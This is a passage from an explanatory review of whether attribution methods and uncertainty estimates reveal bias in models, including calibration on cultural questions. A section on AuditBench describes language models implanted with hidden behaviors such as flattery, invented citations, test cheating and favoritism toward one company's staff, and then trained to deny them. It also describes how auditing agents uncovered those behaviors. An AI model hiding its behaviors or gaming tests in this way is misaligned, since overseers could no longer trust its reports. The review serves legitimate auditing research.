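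A one-point difference between medians on a five-point scale is weak evidence. Informed participants who saw no explanation preferred the biased model to the normal one, which suggests that the medians are noisy. A rating of 3 is also the middle of the scale, so a hospital might well deploy a model that received it. Explanations might still have a modest use as a reason to test a model further.

### Information that a program can read and a person cannot

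In a reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued that the similarity scores were hard to interpret. To show this, they made fake attribution maps out of pure noise for images of simple shapes and scored them against an ideal map, using Adebayo and colleagues' method. The noise scored 0.965, while a perfect explanation scored 1.000.

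Their alternative replaces the human reader with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal models, each from a different random starting point. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell which explanations came from biased models, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% means the explanations contain no usable information about the bias.

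In theory a more precise measure is available. With equal numbers of biased and normal models, the lowest possible classification loss in bits is

$$\ell_{\min} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}}(E_{\text{biased}}, E_{\text{normal}})$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different the two sets of explanations are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Real classifiers seldom came close enough to this minimum for the formula to be useful, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy.

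On one collection of simple shapes, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 71% with extracted concepts to 89% with influential training images. On a collection of three-dimensional shapes, it was 99% to 100% with attribution maps and 57% to 87% with the other two kinds of explanation. The classifiers could often identify a biased model from an image of an unrelated class that did not contain the signal. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in the attribution maps for those images that would have alerted a person to the bias.

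This settles part of the disagreement by showing that explanations can contain information about a bias even on images that don't display it, as the differing X-ray maps had suggested. But it does not give the engineer a working tool. Each classifier learned from dozens of models with the same planted signal it later had to detect, and anyone able to build those training examples already knows which bias to look for.

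### When the examiner has a list of words

Tests on text come closer to the hiring and chatbot examples. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) studied models that label online comments as toxic or harmless. They planted nothing, and got their right answer from counterfactual tests instead. If a comment mentions Muslims, they replace the word with "Christians" and then with "Jews" and see how much the model's probability for its original label changes:

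$$\mathrm{IU}(x)=\Bigl|\,f(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr)\Bigr|$$

$G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group the comment mentions, and $x^{(g')}$ is the comment rewritten for another group. If the model assigns the original an 80% probability of being toxic, and the two rewritten versions 60% and 70%, the individual unfairness is |0.80 − 0.65| = 0.15.

Wang and colleagues then checked whether 16 variants of feature attribution gave high scores to identity words in the comments where this unfairness was high. For race, the best variant on BERT, an older and smaller language model trained for the task, had a correlation of 0.66 with unfairness. This variant deletes one word at a time and ignores whether the model's output rises or falls. For Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot model, the best correlation was 0.32. An approximation of SHAP, one of the surrogate methods that Kruspe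 recommends, had a correlation of 0.21 on BERT and 0.02 on Qwen3-4B.

A weak correlation can still be useful for choosing what to review. Wang and colleagues split 4,000 of Qwen's predictions into halves by the attribution score of the identity words. Swapping the race changed the model's probability by about 5 percentage points on average in the top half and 0.1 points in the bottom half, so a reviewer could skip the bottom half and miss very little. Asking Qwen whether each prediction relied on bias worked much worse. It flagged only 86 predictions, and those were less biased on average than the rest.

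The method does require the examiner to know which words to check. The list can be short. In the gender tests, a handful of pronouns such as "he" and "her" worked nearly as well as 222 words for each gender. An examiner with such a list can also swap the words and measure the effect directly. When Wang and colleagues used both approaches to pick the fairest of several models, swapping was more reliable and usually took less computation.

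A few annotators also saw 48 race-related comments with highlighted words and rated how far each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. Their ratings correlated with measured unfairness at 0.43 under the best explanation method and at about zero under the worst. The method they found easiest to interpret was one of the weaker ones, at 0.12. Because the question mentioned race, the result applies to an auditor who already suspects racial bias.

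Training a model to be fair can also make explanations less reliable. Wang and colleagues trained BERT to put less attention weight on identity words (attention weights determine how the model combines information from different words). Attention-based explanations then became much worse at detecting the remaining bias, while explanations based on deleting words still worked.

### A named feature and a proxy

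*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) used loan decisions as a simpler test of whether people can notice a bias without a hint. The researchers took real loan profiles from a lending website and added either the applicant's gender or the university they had attended. They trained one model to disadvantage women and another to disadvantage graduates of women's colleges. Participants judged ten applicants while seeing the model's prediction for each, and some also saw a bar chart of how much each feature had contributed to the prediction. The researchers did not mention fairness until participants had finished judging the applicants.

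The charts helped participants notice the bias when one of the bars was labeled "gender", but not when it was labeled "university". The information was on the screen, but participants didn't connect particular colleges with women. When Goyal and colleagues told participants that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women, more of them recognized the unfairness, and they approved more of the disadvantaged applicants.

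Many cultural signals resemble the university more than the gender label. A reviewer in London who saw "needful" highlighted for the applicant from Pune could take it for a grammatical mistake that the model was right to penalize.

Goyal and colleagues also found that explanations made people more likely to accept the model's biased decisions, whether or not they had noticed the bias. Explanations may help an auditor investigate a model, but they may also lead an employee who sees them beside every recommendation to make less fair decisions.

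Clearer charts can help people notice bias when the sensitive feature has an obvious name. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people, mostly non-experts, the decisions of a loan model that favored men. Participants who saw a LIME chart or a one-bar SHAP chart, which both state each feature's effect, perceived more bias and trusted the model less than participants who had to infer the effects from line plots. Better understanding reduced trust mainly by making people more aware of the bias. However, the charts listed sex as one of only five features, and participants answered a direct question about whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors".

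More information is not always better. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model to predict who would pass the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Its 93.7% accuracy was high, but lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone passes.

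All 83 participants saw the same eight candidates and the model's predictions. One group saw nothing else, a second also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw those statistics plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar people. The added information was accurate but didn't show which features the model used. The third group agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. In the first group, 12 of 28 people raised a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either of the other groups, but no participant in any group worked out the model's rule.

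The experiment by Correll and colleagues is a warning about dashboards that mix one useful chart with several that only look informative. It is not evidence against attribution, because the researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the rule.

### Searching a chatbot for a planted behavior

An X-ray classifier has one task and a few possible answers, but a chatbot can talk about anything, so an auditor has to work out what to ask it before there is any output to explain. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviors in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Most of them, such as flattering the user or inventing citations, had nothing to do with culture. The closest to a cultural bias was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions.

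The researchers planted each behavior in two ways, by training models on sample conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behavior, which gave 56 models in all. They told the auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, that each model had a hidden behavior but not what it was. After questioning the model, the auditor could make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

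The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues added other tools one at a time, several of which read or altered the model's internal activations. These included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that a person can often name, and activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On the models easiest to audit, such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, the agent did slightly worse on average with these tools than with chat alone.

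Prompting tools did better. The best one used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, and it succeeded in 58.0% of audits. Its advantage came mostly from the models trained on documents. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger resistance to confession, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

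One case resembles what Kruspe hoped for. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For one of these models, an agent using only chat found this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, a subject it would otherwise rarely have tried. It then succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14.

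In other cases the agent had the clue but missed its meaning. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, yet the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Another tool's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. The participants who saw the names of women's colleges also failed to think of the right hypothesis.

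Another planted behavior resembles a bias between groups: the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that used activations helped. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation worked. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how it treated people from different companies. This method exposed the behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A similar approach might show which nationality or religion a chatbot assumes its users have, although AuditBench did not test that.

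In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, which Sheshadri and colleagues summarize, three of four human teams also found an objective planted in a language model. The AI agent's success rates may understate what is now possible, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model and several versions old. But both the teams and the agent knew that there was something to find. An auditor of an ordinary chatbot doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and can't tell when to stop looking.

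### How far a tag resembles a cultural assumption

Some cultural biases involve cues that resemble a hospital tag. For example, "did the needful" is a short, visible phrase that an attribution map can highlight and an examiner can delete. The tests with tags suggest that explanations can point to such a phrase if it appears in the examples someone checks and that person recognizes it.

When a user in Germany asks in English about unemployment insurance and gets an American answer, the question contains no particular word that an attribution map could single out as the cause. The language of the question matters, as the earlier comparison of English and Chinese showed, but every word is in that language. Deleting one word leaves the question in English and the answer American. The most similar planted signal is the blurred background, the one that the attribution maps and concept scores failed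 to identify.

A planted tag is also irrelevant by design, while a person's country can be relevant to some answers and not others, like a patient's sex or race in the earlier medical example. A reader who sees that country influenced an answer still has to judge whether it should have.

Planted behaviors may also be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training on a narrow subject. Both versions were given random web text, and the study examined the difference in their activations on the first five tokens. Although the text had nothing to do with the training, the difference often revealed the subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it pointed to words such as "culinary". An AI investigator given this information was more than twice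 as good at identifying the general subject of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at finding specific details.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these traces. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from training on many examples that all share one idea. A model picks up most of its cultural assumptions from a huge mixture of text on every subject, so we have little reason to expect those assumptions to leave such a clear trace. The comparison also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the bias. The original Llama serves this purpose for a planted behavior, but if a model learned an American default in its first round of training, the earlier copy is a network that can't yet write a sentence.

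The scoring of AuditBench has a related gap. Sheshadri and colleagues left Llama's existing habits in place but counted an audit as successful only if the agent named the planted behavior. An agent that discovered only that Llama gives American rules to users in Germany would have failed the audit.

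## Does bias show up as uncertainty? Tests on planted biases and known groups

Kruspe proposed looking for bias where a model is uncertain. This works only if the model is more uncertain where it is biased. Researchers have tested this by planting misleading cues, similar to the hospital tag, and by comparing a model's uncertainty across known groups of people.

### Images that break a pattern

In *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation*, Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) planted a color cue in a standard collection of small photographs with ten classes. They removed the color from 95% of the images in five classes and from 5% in the other five, so a classifier could use color as a shortcut. Images that broke the pattern, such as a color photograph in a mostly gray class, made up 5% of the data but 20% of the tenth with the highest uncertainty. Someone who checked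 the 1,000 most uncertain images in a set of 10,000 would therefore find 200 of the 500 exceptions, mixed with 800 ordinary images.

A cleaner experiment followed in *Implicit Visual Bias Mitigation by Posterior Estimate Sharpening of a Bayesian Neural Network* (Stone, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2023). A network had to tell the letter "s" from the letter "t", and 95% of the "s" images but only 5% of the "t" images carried a planted cue. Images that broke the pattern had higher average epistemic uncertainty for all four cues, on a scale from 0 to 1:

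| Planted cue | Increase in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Texture of the letter | 0.15 |
| Small square in a random corner | 0.16 |
| Resolution of the whole image | 0.09 |
| Grayscale | 0.20 |

Resolution and grayscale affect the whole image, much like the blurred background that attribution maps failed to locate, so uncertainty can apparently respond to a cue that has no specific location. But it doesn't show what the cue is, and someone would still have to work out what the letters with high uncertainty have in common. The researchers already knew which images were exceptions when they calculated these averages.

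### Why exceptions look uncertain

Stone and colleagues used Bayesian neural networks, which keep several plausible versions of the network instead of one. Epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the versions' predictions:

$$\sigma(x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\bigl(f_m(x)-\mu(x)\bigr)^2}$$

Here $f_m(x)$ is the prediction of version $m$ for image $x$, and $\mu(x)$ is the average over all $M$ versions. Suppose four versions are given an "s" with the usual square in the corner, and their probabilities for "s" are 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.97. The spread is below 0.01. For an "s" without a square, the shape suggests "s" but the missing square suggests "t". Versions that rely more on the square will give "s" a lower probability, so the four probabilities might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, a spread of about 0.15. The training data contained few such letters, so training did little to determine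 how much weight each version gives the square.

Stone and colleagues found that the difference in uncertainty appeared only in the network's final layers, which combine the detected features into a decision. Filters that responded to the square were not noticeably more uncertain than other filters.

The method therefore needs exceptions, but they don't all have to be in the training data. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted handwritten digits into three classes and gave each class its own color in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They trained ensembles of three networks on these images, then tested them on plain images of zero, which belonged to none of the classes. When 95% or even 100% of the training images had the color cue, each network was almost fully confident about the zeros, but the networks chose different classes, so their disagreement was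 close to the maximum.

Disagreement between the networks was a less reliable warning when the cue was subtler. When Wimmer and colleagues colored a single pixel instead of the whole image, the networks' predictions disagreed less, and when every training image had the colored pixel, the predictions began to agree again late in training. If all the networks learn the same shortcut, the disagreement disappears, as it did for the models that shared an American default.

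*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows a similar failure in a simple two-class problem. A spurious signal tilts the boundary between the classes, so the classifier is confidently wrong across a large region with little data. A program that selected only the most uncertain cases for people to label would never select any from that region.

For cultural bias, the exception also has to be visible in the input. A missing square changes how a letter looks, but when someone in Germany asks in English about unemployment insurance, the question may match an American's word for word. The model then can't be less certain for one than for the other.

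### Uncertainty outside the laboratory

In a test with real faces, Stone and colleagues came closer to finding a bias that nobody had specified. They trained a network to distinguish celebrity photographs from pictures of other things, then looked at the faces with the lowest and highest uncertainty. The low-uncertainty faces were mostly well lit, facing forward and lighter-skinned. The high-uncertainty faces varied more in lighting, pose and coloring, or were partly covered by objects. An examiner could notice this pattern without skin-color labels, but it was an impression from a selection of photographs, and skin color was only one of several differences. Stone and colleagues also warn that the link between bias and uncertainty may disappear if the training data over-sample a disadvantaged group.

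Realistic image collections contain many sources of uncertainty other than bias. One collection that Stone and colleagues used in 2023 had 163 images of fishing but 520 in its largest class, and its "racing" class included runners, bicycles and motorcycles. Uncertainty rose for rare and varied images as well as for those that broke a known pattern. Someone who sorted the images by uncertainty would get a list of unusual cases, only some of them related to bias.

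Later work has still made practical use of such lists. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses uncertainty to detect and reduce spurious correlations without group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, uses a simpler test of whether a small disturbance to a training image flips the finished model's prediction. The model learns one rule for the images that fit the spurious pattern but fits each exception in its own way, so its predictions for exceptions flip far more often. On a bird-recognition test, using the flagged images to rebalance training raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when using correct group labels.

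That is a strong result for a method that uses no group labels, but the method requires the original training examples and their correct answers, which users of a closed chatbot don't have.

### Equal uncertainty as a standard of fairness

Another approach starts with known groups and asks whether the model is equally sure about each. Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, call a model fair in this sense if its average uncertainty is the same for both groups:

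$$F_U = \frac{U(\text{group 0})}{U(\text{group 1})} = 1$$

In practice they accept ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, and calculate separate ratios for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

A model can be equally accurate for two groups but more uncertain about one of them. Kuzucu and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which one group's cases lay close to the boundary between the two possible outcomes and the other group's lay farther away. The model was 95% accurate for both, but its aleatoric uncertainty was 4.68 times as high for the group near the boundary. In another artificial dataset, accuracy was 74% for one group and 93% for the other, even though uncertainty was nearly equal, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.05.

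They also tested the measure on COMPAS, a collection of US criminal records that researchers use to predict who will reoffend:

| Group | People | Reoffended | Accuracy | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 52% | 70% | 0.0006 | 0.230 |
| White | 2,103 | 39% | 68% | 0.0004 | 0.158 |
| Men | 4,997 | 48% | 68% | 0.0006 | 0.205 |
| Women | 1,175 | 35% | 77% | 0.0003 | 0.160 |

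The larger groups have the higher epistemic uncertainty here, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. Kuzucu and colleagues suggest that the data for Black defendants and for men have an uneven mix of outcomes, but in the table those two groups are closer to an even split.

An even split makes outcomes harder to predict, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. If only a defendant's race were known, the variance of the outcome, $p(1-p)$, would be about 0.250 for Black defendants and 0.238 for white defendants, a difference of 5%. But the model's aleatoric uncertainty was 46% higher for Black defendants. Kuzucu and colleagues also suspect that the recorded outcomes are biased, but had no unbiased records to test this with.

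Error rates revealed the racial disparity without any measure of uncertainty. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model wrongly predicted that 34% of Black defendants would, compared with 10% of white defendants. The uncertainty gap offered at most a clue about the cause.

Uncertainty offered a better clue in a test that used video diaries to detect depression. Using sound alone, the model had higher uncertainty for women, even though the data included twice as many women as men. Kuzucu and colleagues traced this to the dataset's creators cutting every recording at 596 seconds, which removed more material from women's recordings because they were longer. Three of the four ordinary fairness measures also flagged a disparity, but none could have identified missing information as the reason.

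### Declining to answer when unsure

If uncertainty marks biased decisions, a model that skips its least certain cases should treat groups more equally. In *FairlyUncertain*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) tested this as part of a benchmark of ten datasets, five with yes-or-no outcomes. They chose a privileged and an unprivileged group for each dataset in advance.

In predicting income from US census data, the method with the lowest error abstained on about 17% of people and reduced the error rate from 22% to 18%. The gap between the groups in favorable predictions was 18 percentage points before and 19 after, a difference well within the noise. Abstaining at random left a gap of 17 points. A method designed to equalize outcomes reduced the gap to about 3 points, with an error rate of 23%. Across the datasets, abstaining had no reliable effect on the gap. A model can be confident in predictions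 that follow an unequal pattern, so removing the uncertain ones need not narrow the gap.

Abstaining can also create a new inequality. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that it may widen accuracy gaps, because uncertainty tends to be higher for under-represented groups. A chatbot that declined to answer when unsure might refuse many more questions about Ethiopia than about Britain.

Uncertainty estimates can be fragile. Rosenblatt and Witter varied a technical setting that hardly affected accuracy and found that, under two published ensemble methods, the estimates for some people changed drastically. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such problems. When training largely determines the final model, ensemble members agree even if epistemic uncertainty is high. When training allows many different final models, their disagreement partly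 reflects the random numbers they started from. An auditor could therefore get a different list of suspicious cases from the same data.

### A nurse, a physician and a pronoun

Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, developed a measure for language models, UCerF, that combines certainty with correctness. The model reads a sentence that mentions two occupations and a pronoun, and predicts which occupation the pronoun refers to. It then reads the same sentence with the pronoun's gender changed. For $k$ possible answers, its certainty is

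$$c(x) = \frac{k - 2^{H(x)}}{k-1}$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy in bits. With two occupations, $c$ is 1 if the model is sure of one and 0 if it is evenly split. The desirability $D$ equals $c$ for a correct answer and $-c$ for a wrong one. The fairness of a pair is

$$U = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|D_A - D_B\bigr|$$

so 1 means the model did equally well with both pronouns, and 0 means it was confidently right with one and confidently wrong with the other. These are results from Falcon-40B-Instruct, an older open model:

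| Situation | Pronoun | Nurse | Physician | $D$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician praises nurse's quick response | her | 94.0% | 0.0% | 0.993 | 0.962 |
| | his | 83.4% | 1.3% | 0.918 | |
| Physician compliments nurse's thoroughness | her | 83.0% | 1.7% | 0.897 | 0.552 |
| | his | 38.6% | 37.1% | 0.000 | |
| Nurse hands physician the medical records | him | 13.9% | 60.2% | 0.378 | 0.797 |
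| | her | 39.2% | 28.0% | −0.028 | |

In the sentence about thoroughness, the model correctly chooses "nurse" with both pronouns, so an accuracy test would find no bias. But its certainty drops from 0.897 to 0 when the nurse is a man, which lowers $U$ to $1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.897 - 0) \approx 0.55$.

The medical-records sentence gets a better score even though the model's most likely answer is wrong when the physician is a woman. The score makes more sense if the model picks its words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do. If Falcon chose between the two occupations in proportion to these probabilities, changing the pronoun would raise its error rate from 2% to 49% in the thoroughness sentence and from 19% to 58% in the medical-records sentence. The increase is larger for thoroughness, which matches its worse score.

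UCerF can also detect bias when a model is fully confident in its answer. Suppose a chatbot always answers the unemployment question with American rules. Scoring that answer for a user in the United States and for one in Germany gives $D$ values of 1 and −1, so $U$ is 0. But the tester must think to compare those countries and know the correct answer for each.

A high UCerF score doesn't mean a model is useful. In a test of 17,624 sentences, each with one correct answer, Pythia-1B was the least accurate of ten models but had the highest UCerF score because its confidence was low for both pronouns. Mistral-7B ranked fourth on a standard measure of error gaps but last on UCerF. Wang and colleagues attribute its low UCerF score to high confidence in wrong answers.

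### Uncertainty and explanations on the same records

In a 2026 study, *Uncertainty and Explainability for Equitable Recidivism Prediction*, Del Prete, Mashaallah and Amato applied uncertainty estimates, SHAP and counterfactual explanations to COMPAS. To measure uncertainty, they ran each defendant through the network 200 times with random parts of it switched off. Average uncertainty was only slightly higher for Black defendants (0.046 compared with 0.043). The difference was clearer among the most uncertain predictions, with 28.7% of Black defendants above the cutoff for high uncertainty, compared with 19.5% of white defendants.

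SHAP attributed a larger increase in predicted risk to earlier offenses when the defendant was Black, even when the number of offenses was the same. An examiner could investigate this difference, though SHAP doesn't establish why it arose.

Del Prete and colleagues then took 52 Black defendants whom the model had wrongly labeled high-risk and searched for the smallest changes that would get each one labeled low-risk. On average, the changes made the defendant older and removed earlier offenses. They take this as evidence that the minority population may have little practical way to change the decision. But they report no such search for white defendants, who can't change their age or erase their records either, so the result doesn't show a racial difference.

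They also link the uncertainty gap to a shortage of representative data, although Black defendants are the larger group in COMPAS. Age could explain part of the gap if the Black defendants were younger on average. Uncertainty was higher for younger defendants in this study, and Kuzucu and colleagues found epistemic uncertainty more than four times as high for people under 25 as for those over 45. Neither study separates the effects of race and age.

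### Groups chosen in advance

Most of these comparisons start with a list of groups, and few of the groups are cultures. COMPAS has race, sex and age. The main UCerF test uses male and female pronouns and takes its occupational stereotypes from US labor statistics. Wang and colleagues added a short test on race and religion but ran it on only two models. In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) found that language models' responses vary more for some demographic subgroups than for others, a comparison that also requires someone to define the subgroups.

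Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, studied a topic closer to culture, disagreements about what counts as hate speech. They compared 11 models' predictions with labels from white and non-white men and women. Some models predicted the labels of minority groups accurately but with low confidence, which can't be seen from accuracy alone. The study's score measures how far the model's probabilities are from a person's label, so it reflects agreement with that person as well as uncertainty.

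"Non-white" is a very broad category for finding cultural bias. It could combine annotators from Lagos, Pune and Los Angeles, so a model that fits one city's annotators well and another's badly might look average for the whole group.

In a second analysis, Urbinati and colleagues relied less on such categories. They built a profile for each annotator of how the model's uncertainty varied across the texts that person had labeled, grouped similar profiles into four clusters, and only then checked whether the clusters differed by gender and ethnicity. An auditor could do the same and look within each cluster for a shared language, region or religion, without choosing beforehand which to test. This would require many people to label the same kind of text, and enough information about them to recognize what they share.

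## Do language models signal doubt about cultural facts they get wrong?

Cultural facts allow a more direct test of Kruspe's idea than planted cues or lists of groups. Local people can check the answer to a question about a funeral custom, so a tester can compare a model's doubt with its mistakes. A model can signal doubt by stating low confidence, declining to answer, or giving different answers when asked the same question again. These signals often conflict, and most of the evidence concerns stated confidence.

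### Confident answers about local customs

In *MSQA* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues tested 21 language models on 1,064 short questions in 11 languages, including English, Chinese, Thai and Malay. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources, such as regional forums and folklore websites, instead of translating an English test. One Malay question asks how many times Murut mourners strike a gong at the end of a man's funeral, and how many times for a woman. Each model answered every question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro, itself one of the models tested, graded the answers, and its grades matched those of human graders in 98% of a sample of 600.

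In a separate test, models had to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with each answer. The prompt told them to watch for gaps in their knowledge of other cultures and not to overstate what they knew. Even so, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their confidence score was above 90. The best-calibrated model, GPT-5.2 on its "high" setting, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341, an average gap of 34 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The ECE was 0.391 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.589 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.682 for Qwen3-Next.

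Gemini's figure is hard to reconcile with its 68% accuracy in the main test. Even 100% confidence in every answer would have exceeded that accuracy by only 32 points. Gemini must have answered fewer questions correctly when asked for a confidence score, or been underconfident on some answers.

Confidence scores can help identify mistakes even when ECE is high. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence for every right answer and 91% for every wrong one. On a hard test its ECE would be very high, but an auditor could find every mistake by sorting the answers by confidence. Chen and colleagues do not report whether wrong answers came with lower confidence than right ones, so their result shows that users can't rely on the exact percentages, but leaves open whether the percentages could help identify mistakes.

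Many of the mistakes had a cultural pattern. In 47% of wrong answers, the model named a related but incorrect custom, belief or symbol, often one that is better known around the world. These substitutes are plausible, so a reader from outside the culture would have little reason to question them.

### Declining to answer

Chen and colleagues counted answers that committed to nothing separately from wrong ones. These are the results for five of the models in the main test:

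| Model | Right | No committed answer | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 2.6% | 29.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 1.7% | 43.2% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 17.8% | 34.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 38.8% | 21.7% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-Next | 24.9% | 10.1% | 64.9% | 27.8% |

GPT-5.5 knew more of the answers than Claude Opus 4.7 but gave twice as many wrong ones, because it almost never declined.

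Results from the two Claude versions suggest that a model is somewhat more likely to decline a question it would have answered wrongly than one it would have answered correctly. Opus 4.7 declined 21 percentage points more often than Opus 4.6, and gave 12.4 points fewer wrong answers and 8.6 points fewer right ones. If Opus 4.6 had dropped the same number of answers at random, it would have lost about 9 points of wrong answers and 12 of right ones. The comparison is rough because the two versions may also differ in what they know.

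How often the model declined to answer also varied by language. Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 out of 100 in French but 30.8 in Russian, 16.9 in Thai and 11.3 in Chinese. Chen and colleagues describe the Chinese and Thai results as a collapse in performance, but some of the drop must come from declined questions, because the questions it failed to answer correctly in Chinese, Thai and Russian outnumber all its wrong answers on the whole test. An auditor could count declined answers by language without an answer key, and without suspecting any particular culture. The auditor could then investigate languages with high counts, although the cause might be how the developer trained the model to respond in that language rather than what the model knows.

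Evidence from Korea suggests that language models can be confident about cultural facts they get wrong. For *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) wrote 938 questions about Korean subjects, from national holidays to television shows, and tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best standard model, a 14-billion-parameter one from the Korean company Naver, answered 31.6% correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.615. Llama 3.1 70B answered 15.6% correctly, with an ECE of 0.714, and declined to answer only 0.2% of the questions.

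Ko and colleagues then translated the same questions into English. Llama declined 40.5% of them and got 27.2% right. Its wrong answers fell from 84.1% to 32.4%, and its ECE on the questions it answered fell to 0.298. On a separate English test that mostly covers subjects from the English-speaking world, it declined 65.3%, although the grading rules there were looser. How often Llama declined therefore depended much more on the language of the question than on how foreign the subject was. An auditor testing the model in English would conclude that it often declines questions about Korea that it can't answer correctly, while someone asking in Korean would almost never see it decline.

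The Naver model also declined far more often in English (44.9%, up from 6.1%), but it answered only 8.5% of questions correctly and its ECE barely changed. When Ko and colleagues turned on its written reasoning, it nearly stopped declining in English. Its correct answers rose from 8.5% to 15.3%, and its wrong answers from 46.7% to 84.1%. Most of the other large models rarely declined in either language.

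A model's wording can also mislead. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined how strongly models phrase their answers to translated exam questions. It reports that 18% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers in Mandarin were wrong, compared with 11% in English. People rely on confident wording, as a later section discusses.

### Unfamiliar culture or hard questions

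The MSQA results don't show that culture causes the overconfidence, because Chen and colleagues did not measure calibration on equally difficult questions about other subjects. Models may be just as overconfident about obscure chemistry. The questions are hard even when they cover the culture that models know best. One English question, for example, is about the symbol in a British pottery maker's 1947 stamp. GPT-5.5 scored 58.8 on the English questions and 55.6 overall.

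The way researchers chose the questions also makes models look more overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model claims 80% confidence on 100 questions and gets 80 right. If researchers remove half of the questions it got right because they seem too easy, 40 right answers and 20 wrong ones remain. Its confidence is still 80%, but its accuracy is now 67%, so it appears overconfident by 13 points. Chen and colleagues tried their questions on three models and sent the ones the models usually got right to staff, who could revise or replace them. Ko and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of four strong models had failed. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to make the same mistakes, so this selection probably also lowered the accuracy of models that weren't used to choose the questions. Selection alone is unlikely to explain gaps of 40 to 60 points.

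Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect. One sample question printed in *MSQA* gives 1916 as the year Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal, but this happened in 1815. A model that confidently gave the correct year would count as overconfident.

A more recent test comes closer to separating culture from language. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked two models how confident they were before they answered questions in English and in Marathi, the main language of Pune. Some of the Marathi questions were translations of English trivia and others concerned the local region. The ECE was:

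| Model | English trivia | Trivia translated into Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.378 |

Translation alone made little difference to the error, but local content raised it by more than 0.2 for both models. If the local questions were harder, that would explain part of the increase.

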